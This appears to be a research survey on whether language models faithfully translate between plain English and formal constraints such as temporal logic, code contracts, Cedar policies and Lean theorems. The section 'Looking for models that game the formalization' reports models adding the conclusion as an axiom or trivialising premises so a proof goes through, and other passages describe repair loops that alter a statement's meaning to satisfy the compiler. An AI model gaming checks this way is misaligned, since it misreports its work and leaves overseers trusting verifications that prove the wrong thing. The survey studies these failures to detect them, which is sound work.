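# Faithfulness of language models translating between formal constraints and plain English

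## Formal constraints, plain English and what a faithful translation preserves

A formal constraint specifies which behaviours a system may show, and is written in a language with exact rules of meaning. Programmers attach such constraints to functions, engineers write them for lifts and aircraft, and administrators use them to control who can open which file. Because the rules are exact, a program called a verifier can often prove that a system obeys a constraint, or find a case where it does not. People mostly state what they want in English, and translating that into logic used to take a specialist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. Autoformalization is the use of a model to translate English into a formal language. Informalization is the reverse, and it lets people who cannot read the notation understand the constraint.

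Either step can change the meaning. The change does the most harm when the output is well formed and every tool accepts it, but it allows something the author didn't intend or forbids something the author needed. A garbled translation does little harm because a compiler rejects it at once.

The example throughout is this English rule: *The agent may delete a record only if a supervisor has approved that deletion beforehand.* The agent is any software that tidies a database on its own.

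### One rule in four notations

First-order logic describes things and the relations between them. It uses ∀ for "every", ∃ for "there is", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then". The deletion rule becomes:

∀d (Deletion(d) → ∃a (Approval(a) ∧ BySupervisor(a) ∧ SameRecord(a, d) ∧ Before(a, d)))

In words: for every deletion d there is an approval a that came from a supervisor, concerned the same record, and came before d.

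Temporal logic has operators for time built in: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", and W, "weak until". A catalogue of ready-made formulas, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, lists "S precedes P" as ¬P W S, which gives:

¬delete W approve

The formula holds if no deletion ever happens, or if none happens until an approval does. This is looser than the rule in two ways. First, the formula no longer restricts deletions after a single approval, so if a supervisor approves the removal of record 17 on Monday, the agent may delete the rest of the database on Tuesday. Second, the operator W allows approval and deletion to happen at the same instant, which "beforehand" excludes. The catalogue's stricter formula for one event occurring before another, here ¬delete W (approve ∧ ¬delete), fixes the second problem. Fixing the first takes a separate formula for each record.

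A code contract attaches conditions to one piece of code: preconditions, which the code may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which it must guarantee about its results. The standard notation is the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}. It means that whenever P holds at the start and the code C finishes, Q holds at the end. With approved(r) as shorthand for the three conditions on the approval, a function that removes record r might have the contract:

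{approved(r)} delete(r) {r ∉ store}

The function now assumes approval, so the caller has to keep the rule. A contract allows any behaviour on inputs that fail its precondition, as *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write contracts, states in its definitions. The function above could therefore wipe a record for a caller with no approval and still meet its contract. A verifier can enforce the rule only in calling code it can examine. To bind the function itself, the author has to move the condition into the postcondition: {true} delete(r) {removed(r) → approved(r)}. More generally, extra postconditions tighten a contract and extra preconditions loosen it, which is easy to get backwards.

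An access policy is a set of rules that decides, request by request, who may do what to which object. Cedar is a language for such policies. Its rules have the form effect (principal, action, resource), followed by optional "when" and "unless" conditions, according to *AutoCedar* (2026), which has models write Cedar policies. The principal is whoever makes the request. For the deletion rule:

permit (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource) when { context.approved };

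AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar rules can also govern the tools that an AI agent calls. The "only" in "only if" comes from a default in Cedar, not from that line. According to Cedar's documentation, no request goes through without a specific permit, and a matching forbid rule overrides any permit. A second permit rule elsewhere in the same policy, such as one that gives administrators' agents unrestricted access, would therefore cancel the "only" even if that line stayed the same. Cedar also checks the condition against a single request, so information about earlier events has to be in a field of the request's context, here "approved", which another program fills in.

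### Meaning as the set of allowed behaviours

The four notations range over different things, but each constraint allows some behaviours and forbids the rest, so its meaning can be taken to be the set it allows. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does this for programs that run indefinitely. It defines an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. For a contract, the behaviours are pairs of input and output, and for a policy, they are requests. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to English. It assigns an English text the set of behaviours that its user intends, which for ambiguous text means "the reading the user has in mind".

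This report therefore defines the intent as the set of behaviours the writer of the English wants to allow. A translation is **faithful** if it allows exactly that set. It is **too weak** if it allows something the writer meant to forbid, and **too strong** if it forbids something the writer meant to allow.

For the deletion rule, suppose each request arrives with exactly one approval, and three yes/no facts about that approval matter: whether it came from a supervisor, whether it concerned the record being deleted, and whether it came before the deletion. These three facts distinguish eight kinds of deletion request.

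| From a supervisor? | For this record? | Before the deletion? | Intended rule | "Supervisor" dropped | "This record" dropped as well | Contradictory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permit | permit | permit | forbid |
| no | yes | yes | forbid | permit | permit | forbid |
| yes | no | yes | forbid | forbid | permit | forbid |
| no | no | yes | forbid | forbid | permit | forbid |
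| yes | yes | no | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| no | yes | no | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| yes | no | no | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| no | no | no | forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| **Kinds permitted** | | | **1** | **2** | **4** | **0** |

If the rule omits "supervisor", an intern's approval counts, and perhaps the agent's own. If it also omits "this record", any earlier approval of anything is enough. A contradictory rule, such as one that requires a single approval to come both before and after the deletion, permits nothing.

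The contradictory rule never violates the English sentence, taken literally. "Only if" forbids deletion when the condition isn't met, so an agent that never deletes anything complies. The author presumably also wants approved deletions to go through, and the table is based on that assumption. Faithfulness therefore has to mean that the two sets are equal, because a test that checked only for forbidden deletions would give the useless rule a perfect score.

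One-way conditions cause trouble in real contracts as well. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled the contract "strong". It required each element of the result to occur in both lists but did not require the result to include every common element, so the empty list always passed.

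A constraint can be too strong and too weak at the same time. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) describes a postcondition that a model wrote for a function returning the largest prime factor of n. The postcondition omitted the programmer's assumption that n was greater than 1 and not itself prime, so a verifier reported a bug in the correct program at n = 1. It also omitted the requirement that the factor be the largest, so it would accept 2 as the answer for 12.

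### Two slips that keep every word

A careful reader might notice that a translation has dropped a condition, but errors that keep all the rule's terms and rearrange them can be harder to spot.

Reversing the implication gives the rule "if a supervisor has approved the deletion beforehand, the agent deletes the record". For each of the eight kinds of request, the agent can delete the record or hold off, so there are sixteen cases to compare. The intended rule allows nine of them: holding off in all eight, and deleting in one. The reversed rule allows fifteen, forbidding only holding off when a supervisor has approved the deletion beforehand. It is too weak because it allows all seven kinds of unauthorised deletion, and too strong because it requires the approved deletion, which the author meant only to permit.

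In temporal logic the reversed rule is □(approve → ◇delete), a pattern called response. *Specification Checking*, a set of teaching slides on the same catalogue, describes response as like a converse of precedence. In Alpern and Schneider's scheme, the original rule is a safety property, meaning that a violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it. The reversed rule is a liveness property, meaning that any finite stretch of behaviour can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. An agent that has gone a year without deleting an approved record may still delete it tomorrow. An auditor who checked the agent's log against the reversed formula would therefore never find a violation, however many records the agent had deleted without permission.

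Quantifiers can change places too. The first-order version above begins "for every deletion there is an approval". Swapped, it begins "there is an approval such that for every deletion":

∃a ∀d (Deletion(d) → (Approval(a) ∧ BySupervisor(a) ∧ SameRecord(a, d) ∧ Before(a, d)))

The swapped formula is stricter than the original because a single approval has to fit every deletion, though in English it sounds like a blanket permission and therefore laxer. If the agent deletes records 17 and 18 on two separate approvals, the original formula allows it and the swapped one forbids it. These two deletions form a distinguishing case, a concrete example that one constraint allows and another forbids. The table of eight kinds could not show this difference because it covers only one deletion at a time.

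### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its constraint, which means that everything the system can do lies within the set of behaviours the constraint allows. Validation checks whether that constraint was the right one. NASA's software handbook describes validation as a process of ensuring that the right behaviours "have been defined".

Success at verification is very weak evidence of validation, and can even be misleading. An agent that deletes records on an intern's approval passes verification, with a full mathematical proof, against the version of the rule that lacks "supervisor". *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case in the programming language Rust. The function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists, but a generated contract fixed the length of the result without requiring the result to belong to the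 collection. Given the collection {[1,2], [3]}, the contract permits [9], and the verifier accepted the file. In the extreme case, a precondition that no input can meet, or a postcondition that every output meets, makes the proof succeed for any program.

Wang and colleagues point out that weak constraints are easier to prove, so a workflow that produces looser contracts can look better if judged on acceptance alone. In their data, only 42.3% of accepted files passed three further checks of meaning without a flag. A constraint that is too weak produces no error message, so constraints that are too strong are probably noticed sooner in daily use, when a verifier rejects a correct program or an agent refuses to delete a record for someone with a good reason to delete it.

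### "Sound" and "complete" change places

Papers in this field mostly use "sound" and "complete" for the two halves of faithfulness, and they disagree about which is which.

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Richter and Wehrheim similarly call a contract sound if a violation always indicates a real bug, and complete if it catches every buggy program. In *SpecRL*, too, a specification is sound if it allows all of the program's behaviours. Under these definitions, the empty postcondition "ensures true" is sound because nothing violates it, and an unsound specification is too strong.

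Dai and colleagues call a formula sound when everything it allows is intended, and complete when it allows everything intended. An unsound formula is therefore too weak, and "ensures true" is about as unsound as a formula can be. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest position at which a list of numbers goes down, or to return −1 if it never does. The most common formula they sampled from one model allowed the correct answer for every list, but also always allowed −1. They call this formula complete but unsound, whereas Lahiri would call it sound but incomplete.

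Wang and colleagues study code contracts but agree with Dai, so the split does not follow the division between work on code and work on logic. The disagreement extends to individual clauses. Richter and Wehrheim place the requirement that a generated precondition admit only valid inputs under soundness, while Wang and colleagues place it under completeness.

Papers also differ in what they compare a specification against. *SpecRL* compares it against the program as written and does not try to infer intent that is missing from the code. If the program has a bug, a specification that reproduces the bug exactly is sound and complete in that sense, but unfaithful to the intent. The rest of this report restates all of these results in terms of "too weak" and "too strong".

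### Why no program can settle the match with intent

Software can often decide whether two formulas allow the same set. Comparing a formula with somebody's intent is harder, partly because, as Dai and colleagues note, only the user knows the intended set. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 papers on translation into formal languages and concluded that a fully formal check of equivalence "appears impossible even in principle". They distinguish the equivalence criterion, which defines when the two texts mean the same thing, from the validation criterion, which is the computable substitute that researchers use. These substitutes can be quite loose. One project on logic puzzles counted a translation as correct if a theorem prover reached the right answer from it, but a wrong translation can also lead to the right answer.

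Translation is difficult partly because the source can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one user expects [1,2,3,4], while another expects [1,3,4], with every repeated number removed. Both readings can be formalized exactly, but the English alone doesn't determine which one the user meant. The phrase "that deletion" in the deletion rule is also ambiguous. If the agent deletes record 17 with approval, someone restores it, and the agent deletes it again, the rule doesn't specify whether the old approval still counts. The formula above compares only records, so it treats the old approval as valid. The rule's author may never have considered this case, and if so, there is no settled intent for the formula to match.

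The English also leaves out assumptions that everybody involved takes for granted. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) makes this precise by distinguishing a requirement R, which concerns the world, from a specification S, which concerns only what happens at the boundary between the world and the machine. Satisfying S brings about R only under assumptions E about the environment, written E, S ⊢ R (R follows from E and S together). The deletion rule is about a supervisor making a decision, but the software has access only to a table row with "supervisor" in one column and a time in another. For the rule to hold in the office as well as in the database, E must include the assumptions that only supervisors can create such rows, that nobody shares a password, and that the clocks agree. The English sentence includes none of these assumptions, so a translator who works from it alone cannot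 recover them.

The predicate name BySupervisor looks meaningful, but the logic treats it as a bare symbol. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, write that "hints are not meanings", since renaming every predicate to P₁, P₂ and R leaves the formula logically the same. In a 1970s passage quoted in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggests doing the same to an AI program, replacing its suggestive English names with meaningless ones to see whether its author still admires it.

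Brunello and colleagues conclude that whether a formula represents a sentence depends on the vocabulary of symbols, the labelling that gives each symbol its meaning in English, and the background theory of facts taken as given. Changing any of these can change whether a formula represents the deletion rule.

The choice of predicates limits what a formula can express. For "Every student passed some exam", Brunello and colleagues give one formula that relates students to exams, one with a single predicate PassedSomeExam, and one that includes grades. All three can be correct, but the single predicate leaves no way to record which exam a student passed. One can likewise shorten the deletion rule to ∀d (Deletion(d) → Approved(d)), with a similar loss of detail.

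The faithfulness of this short formula depends entirely on the labelling. It is faithful if Approved(d) stands for "a supervisor approved deletion d beforehand", but too weak if Approved(d) stands for "somebody approved deletion d".

The background theory matters because it determines which cases can arise. In an office where the software lets only supervisors create approvals, the rows of the table with "no" in the first column never occur, so dropping "supervisor" from the rule changes nothing. In an office where anyone can click "approve", the same omission lets a non-supervisor's approval satisfy the rule.

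Jackson's remedy for loose names is the designation, a written rule for recognising what a formal term denotes in the world. For Mother(x, y) he recommends "x is the genetic mother of y", because "mother" alone leaves it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. He accepts that such rules are never perfect. To show the harm that can result without them, he cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator on the control panel should have shown whether a valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The panel indicated that the valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. A formula containing ValveShut(v, t) would have looked correct under either meaning of the term.

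For a small enough problem, much of this can be avoided by checking every case. Mensfelt and colleagues describe a project that translated stories about simple two-player games into a logic program, then queried the program for every combination of moves and compared the payoffs with a list of correct answers. A supervisor could do the same for the deletion rule by filling in the eight rows by hand, and a program could then compare any candidate formula with the result. The comparison would be exact for those eight rows, but someone has to choose the three questions that define them, and those questions may leave out something important. For example, the table would not show that a supervisor gave an approval on Monday and withdrew it an hour later, because that case has "yes" in all three columns.

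## Translating English into logical and mathematical statements

Most of the evidence on how often models change a statement's meaning when translating it comes from mathematics. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Yuhuai Wu and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. Many recent studies use Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib, its large shared library of definitions.

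Two versions of the deletion rule mean the same if they allow the same behaviours. That test doesn't work for true theorems. They all hold in every case, so it would count Pythagoras's theorem as equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A faithful translation of a theorem has to make the same claim about the same objects, under the same assumptions.

### From a sentence to a file that compiles

In the usual procedure, the model receives a prompt containing the English sentence, instructions on Lean's syntax and often a few library definitions. It writes a formal statement, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go. The compiler then accepts the file or returns error messages, which the model uses to try again.

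Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, built an agent of this kind around GPT-5.2. It could also get a draft from a specialised translation model, look up names in Mathlib and search the web. In one logged run, on a statement about polynomials, the agent ran a first attempt through the compiler, looked up four possible library names, chose to state that the polynomial's degree was not zero, and ran the compiler again. A run stopped when Lean first accepted the file. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but the software did not enforce it.

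Compiling shows that every name in the file exists and that the parts fit together by type. In Lean, the deletion rule might read:

∀ d, Deletion d → ∃ a, Approval a ∧ BySupervisor a ∧ SameRecord a d ∧ Before a d

The file also compiles without "BySupervisor a". It compiles with "Before d a" too, which requires approval after the deletion, as long as approvals and deletions both have the type "event". If the author had given them separate types, the compiler would have rejected the swap. Types can catch an error of meaning only when the vocabulary gives different types to the things being confused.

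*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a first run in which all five formalizations were empty files, yet met the success criterion because an empty file compiles. The developers then added guards, each of which stopped one kind of failure but let the next one through. After they required at least one substantive declaration, the next failure was a definition that made "congruent number" mean simply "True". (A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle with rational sides, and many numbers aren't.) Another output stated only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem.

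A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to insert errors of meaning into correct Lean statements. Of the 70,832 altered statements, 56,673 (80%) compiled. The rest failed mainly because of outdated syntax and clashes between library files, which had little to do with the inserted errors.

### The gap between compiling and faithful output

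*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) sorts translations into four groups by whether Lean accepts the statement and whether a judge finds it equivalent to the English. A translation can pass both tests or fail both. It can also express the right idea in invalid Lean, for example by using a name that doesn't exist, in which case the compiler always reports an error. The fourth group contains silent shifts, which change the meaning but leave the output well formed, so the compiler reports nothing. In one example, the claim that a sequence has a limit becomes a Lean statement that its sum converges. The sequence 1, 1, 1, … has a limit, but its sum grows forever.

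Zhang and colleagues measured the size of that last cell on 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They counted an output as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 outputs randomly sampled from another system. It rarely accepted an unfaithful statement but rejected some faithful ones, so the researchers also worked out how many of the rejections were real translation errors.

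| System | Compiles (%) | Accepted as faithful (%) | Compiles but rejected (points) | Real translation errors among these (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
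| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 83.3 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0 | 83.3 | 12.8 | 1.3 |

Human reviewers supplied the agent's entry in the last column. For the other systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections after they were tested on cases that humans had already labelled. Every system except the agent had one attempt and no tools. The five systems listed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are smaller models trained specifically in Lean.

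More than a quarter of the agent's files that compiled (54 of 198) were wrong, compared with at least 60% of the statements from Kimina-Autoformalizer that compiled. Many of the single-attempt systems' errors were crude, such as statements that are true by definition or assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

The gap between the agent's compiling and accepted statements comes largely from its repair loop. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with every combination of its tools. Adding only compiler feedback to plain GPT-5.2 raised the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed on meaning also rose, from 9 to 76. A model can remove an error message by fixing the Lean or by changing what the statement claims, and the compiler accepts both. A long repair is a warning sign, since with feedback on, the judges accepted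 82.9% of outputs from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements presumably take more steps, so run length alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced more statements that compiled than the agent did. Only 4 of their 54 rejections were due to translation errors. The rest were due to mistakes by GPT-5.2, the only judge in this comparison, or to defective textbook statements. GPT-5.2 graded one of two identical texts 10 and the other 2. In nine pairs, it accepted one statement and rejected the other, although Lean proved the two equivalent.

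Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30 out of 100 statements are unfaithful, it rejects 27 of those and 7 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1 in 100 is unfaithful, about 8% are. The gap between the share of statements that compile and the share the judge accepts was therefore a fair measure of how often older systems were unfaithful, but for the newest systems it mostly reflects the judge's errors.

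The error figures for these two models are still minimums. Nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own rejections. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training.

### Comparing with a reference formalization

When a trusted formal version exists, software can compare a new translation with it by trying to prove that each implies the other. For the deletion rule, the reference R requires a supervisor's approval, while a candidate C that omits "supervisor" accepts anyone's approval. R implies C, since any deletion with a supervisor's approval has an approval. C doesn't imply R, because an intern's approval satisfies C but not R. The candidate is therefore too weak. If C implied R but R didn't imply C, it would be too strong.

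Testing equivalence by proof works well when the proofs are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this test called BEq to compare 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statements, and Lean proved 113 pairs equivalent (61.7%). It succeeded on all 46 pairs written in essentially the same form, but on only 67 of the 137 written differently. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, since failing to find a proof within a limited search doesn't show that none exists. A low score can therefore mean that the translations were unusual or the prover was weak.

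Equivalence checks can also match theorems that make different claims. Any two true theorems imply each other, because a prover can ignore the first and prove the second from scratch. BEq guards against this by requiring each proof to use the statement it starts from. Even then, Zhang and colleagues note, a proved equivalence is only evidence that two statements make the same claim. Constraints such as the deletion rule mostly avoid this problem, because they are true of some behaviours and false of others.

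Vocabulary is a bigger obstacle for constraints. A prover can't compare the short version of the rule, ∀d (Deletion(d) → Approved(d)), with the long one until somebody defines Approved in terms of the other predicates. The reference may also be wrong. In one comparison, human reviewers had accepted a statement that used Lebesgue's definition of the integral, although the textbook meant Riemann's, so a correct translation would not have matched it.

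### How statements go wrong

For FormalRx, Wang and colleagues reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs of English and Lean statements and sorted the translation errors into 28 categories. The categories fall into three groups: errors in the mathematical content, errors in the conditions under which a statement holds, and errors that arise because Lean computes something differently from ordinary mathematics. The examples below are theirs, except the matrix example, which is from Zhang and colleagues.

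| Error | English source | Lean version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted premise | A matrix group contains the identity matrix | Leaves out that the matrices are invertible | False: Lean gives a non-invertible matrix the inverse 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample |
| Swapped quantifier | For some k, k·2ⁿ + 1 is composite for every n | Says this of every k | False: k = 1 and n = 1 give 3, a prime |
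| Wrong connective | The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are distinct | For all i and j, i ≠ j **and** aᵢ ≠ aⱼ | Nothing satisfies the assumption, since i can equal j, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes |
| Changed type | Subtraction on ordinary numbers | Subtraction on natural numbers | 3 − 5 comes out as 0 |
| Altered bound | The numbers 1 to 50 | The numbers 1 to 49 | Loses right triangles such as 30, 40, 50 |
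| Shifted range | Count the subsets of {1, …, 100} with no two consecutive numbers | Does the same for {0, …, 99} | The count stays the same, so the claim remains true |

The wrong connective is especially harmful because it makes the theorem easier to prove. The matrix example shows how hard some errors are to see. One human reviewer gave it 10 out of 10 and another gave it 2, and the two judge models gave it 6 and 10.

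The effect of an omission depends on where it happens, as with preconditions and postconditions in a contract. Omitting "Deletion d", to the left of the arrow, would make the Lean version of the deletion rule too strong, because it would require a supervisor's approval for every event in the database. Omitting "BySupervisor a", to the right, would make the rule too weak.

Claude Sonnet 4 inserted the errors in FormalRx's collection on request, so their frequencies don't show which errors are common in practice. Missing premises make up the largest share, at 13.79%. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, on the collection to detect, name and locate errors. They scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. On inserted errors, FormalRx-8B scored 0.71 for naming the category, against 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model.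 On natural errors, where models only had to judge whether a translation was faithful, FormalRx-8B scored 0.60 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.74.

Detailed diagnoses seem to help a translator repair its errors. On 100 problems, a translator given FormalRx's diagnosis of each error went from solving 42 to solving 49 over three rounds. When given only a "wrong" verdict from another checker, it reached 44.

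Ordinary software can catch some of these errors without a reference. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes 12 automatic checks for Lean. One tries to prove that each subtraction on natural numbers can't give a result below zero. Another tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions, which would catch the wrong connective in the table. Neither check would catch a missing "supervisor", because the weaker rule is still logically consistent.

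### False statements that come out true

Most tests of translators use true statements. A translator that tends to produce provable statements can do well on these without following the source closely, so Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) also used false ones in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it false, so that a faithful translation would also be false.

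A prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. The translator had introduced an error if a true step became a false formal statement, and had silently corrected the step if a false one became true. Judges rated 97.8% of the alterations as effective, so few of the apparent corrections can come from steps that were still true after being altered.

In one example, a step correctly derived 45 from 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers changed the 45 to 51. Kimina correctly declared x a real number when given the original step, but declared it a natural number when given the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including 51.

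All four specialised translators in the study (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) often silently corrected false steps, turning them into true statements. The general-purpose models tested (Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did this much less. Goedel was the best of the specialised translators on true steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that these corrections are a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs.

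The habit may help a mathematician who made a typing error and wants the theorem proved, but it defeats the purpose when someone translates an argument to find its mistakes. The same would apply to a manager who formalizes a badly drafted policy to see what it really permits.

The test counts only failures that a prover can confirm, so its results are lower bounds on the number of failures. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could pass the test by turning every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1.

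### Looking for models that game the formalization

A model that writes both the formal statement and its proof can easily succeed by changing the statement until the proof works. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. Each problem consists of premises in English and a conclusion that may or may not follow from them. The model writes the premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks the proof but not whether the axioms match the English. Kim and colleagues counted an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allowed a proof that a faithful one would not have, regardless of intent.

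In some runs the model chose its own answer. In others, the prompt specified which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The researchers asked for proofs in both directions, since a faithful translation should support at most one.

The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and models that couldn't find a proof mostly reported this. When the models chose their own answers, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. Across all these conditions, a judge model rated the translation as faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers examined. The hint raised the unfaithful share of wrong answers from 16.0% to 34.7%, but these percentages represent only 12 and 17 cases.

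Kim and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first wrote the translation, and then had to prove the conclusion from it without changing the translation. This exposed two kinds of unfaithfulness. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a proof attempt failed. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, and its errors were mistranslated premises in the first step.

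In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that medals won where an event is held are won at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became the same sentence. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would "make the theorem trivial".

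A simple comparison of the axioms before and after the second step detects what GPT-5 did but not what DeepSeek-R1 did, because in that case nothing changed between the steps. The judge model also missed what DeepSeek-R1 did, as well as a translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only the kinds of unfaithfulness that these checks could detect, in two models that are no longer current.

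Both kinds would matter for the deletion rule. A model that has to prove an agent complies with the rule could add the axiom that every user is a supervisor, which a reviewer could find by comparing files. Or it could define "supervisor" from the start as anyone with a login, which comparing files would not reveal.

### How much rewording changes the output

A faithful translator should give equivalent results for two sentences that mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests models on theorems and proofs paraphrased in four styles. On miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level problems, the share of fully correct outputs from Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% depending on the style. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% on the original wording to 12.7% in one style, while ProofBridge fell from 21.3% to 17.6% in two styles. No style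 was best for every model, and the ranking of models changed with the wording. These scores cover the proof as well as the statement, so they don't isolate changes in the statement's meaning.

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) also found that close paraphrases changed whether outputs compiled and how they scored for meaning. It scored meaning with BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases and is a poor measure of meaning. In an example from Wang and colleagues' work on FormalRx, a faithful Lean statement had a BLEU score of 0.74 against its English source, while an unfaithful one that replaced multiplication with addition scored 1.15 against its own source.

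Rewording an English statement can change the meaning of the model's formal translation, or it can just produce code that doesn't compile. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) notes that earlier work hadn't shown which of these happens. The difference matters because the compiler reports a library name that doesn't exist, so the user only loses some time, but the user gets no warning if the model drops an assumption.

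Outputs also vary when the wording stays the same. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave models the same requirement five times in separate sessions. Only 37% of pairs of GPT-5.2's formulas had the same structure, the lowest rate among six models, yet GPT-5.2 was the most accurate. Several of its formulas had the same meaning despite differing in form. A study of paraphrases therefore needs to compare their outputs with those from repeated runs on the original wording, and to compare the meanings of the formulas rather than their text.

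### Error counts for temporal logic

Newcomb and Ochoa's study is closer to the deletion rule than the work on theorems is, because it uses requirements for real systems. They chose 15 requirements from seven specification documents, collected 450 formulas from six models, and judged each by hand, accepting any formula logically equivalent to their own. About three quarters were correct. GPT-5.2 averaged 83% correct, and GPT-5 mini, the weakest, averaged 63%.

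The researchers recorded these errors in the incorrect formulas, some of which had more than one:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| Badly formulated proposition (the English meaning given to a symbol) | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 |
| Proposition defined but never used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
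| Implication that the requirement doesn't contain | 7 |
| Operator used incorrectly | 6 |
| Invalid syntax | 2 |

Only 2 of the 137 errors were syntax errors, the kind a parser is sure to report. Any comparison of formulas would also miss the 29 badly formulated propositions, because the fault is in the English label, not the logic.

Length and apparent difficulty were poor predictors of failure. All the models were right every time on a requirement that the researchers had rated hard, because its wording followed a clear pattern: keep retrying until one of several things happens. The worst results came from a short requirement that allowed manual override except under two named conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. GPT-5 mini, for example, wrote:

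G((a & !e & !h) → Xp)

G means "always", X means "at the next step" and ! means "not". Under the formula, if automatic mode (a) is on and neither condition (e or h) holds, then override is permitted (p) at the next step. When one of the conditions holds, the left side is false and the formula is satisfied whether or not override is permitted, so it never forbids an override. This is the same mistake as reversing the "only if" in the deletion rule.

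The second-worst result, 27%, was for a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and others may only listen. Many formulas covered only one of these groups. The sample of 15 requirements is small, but both failures involve permissions and exceptions, which make up most rules for an AI agent.

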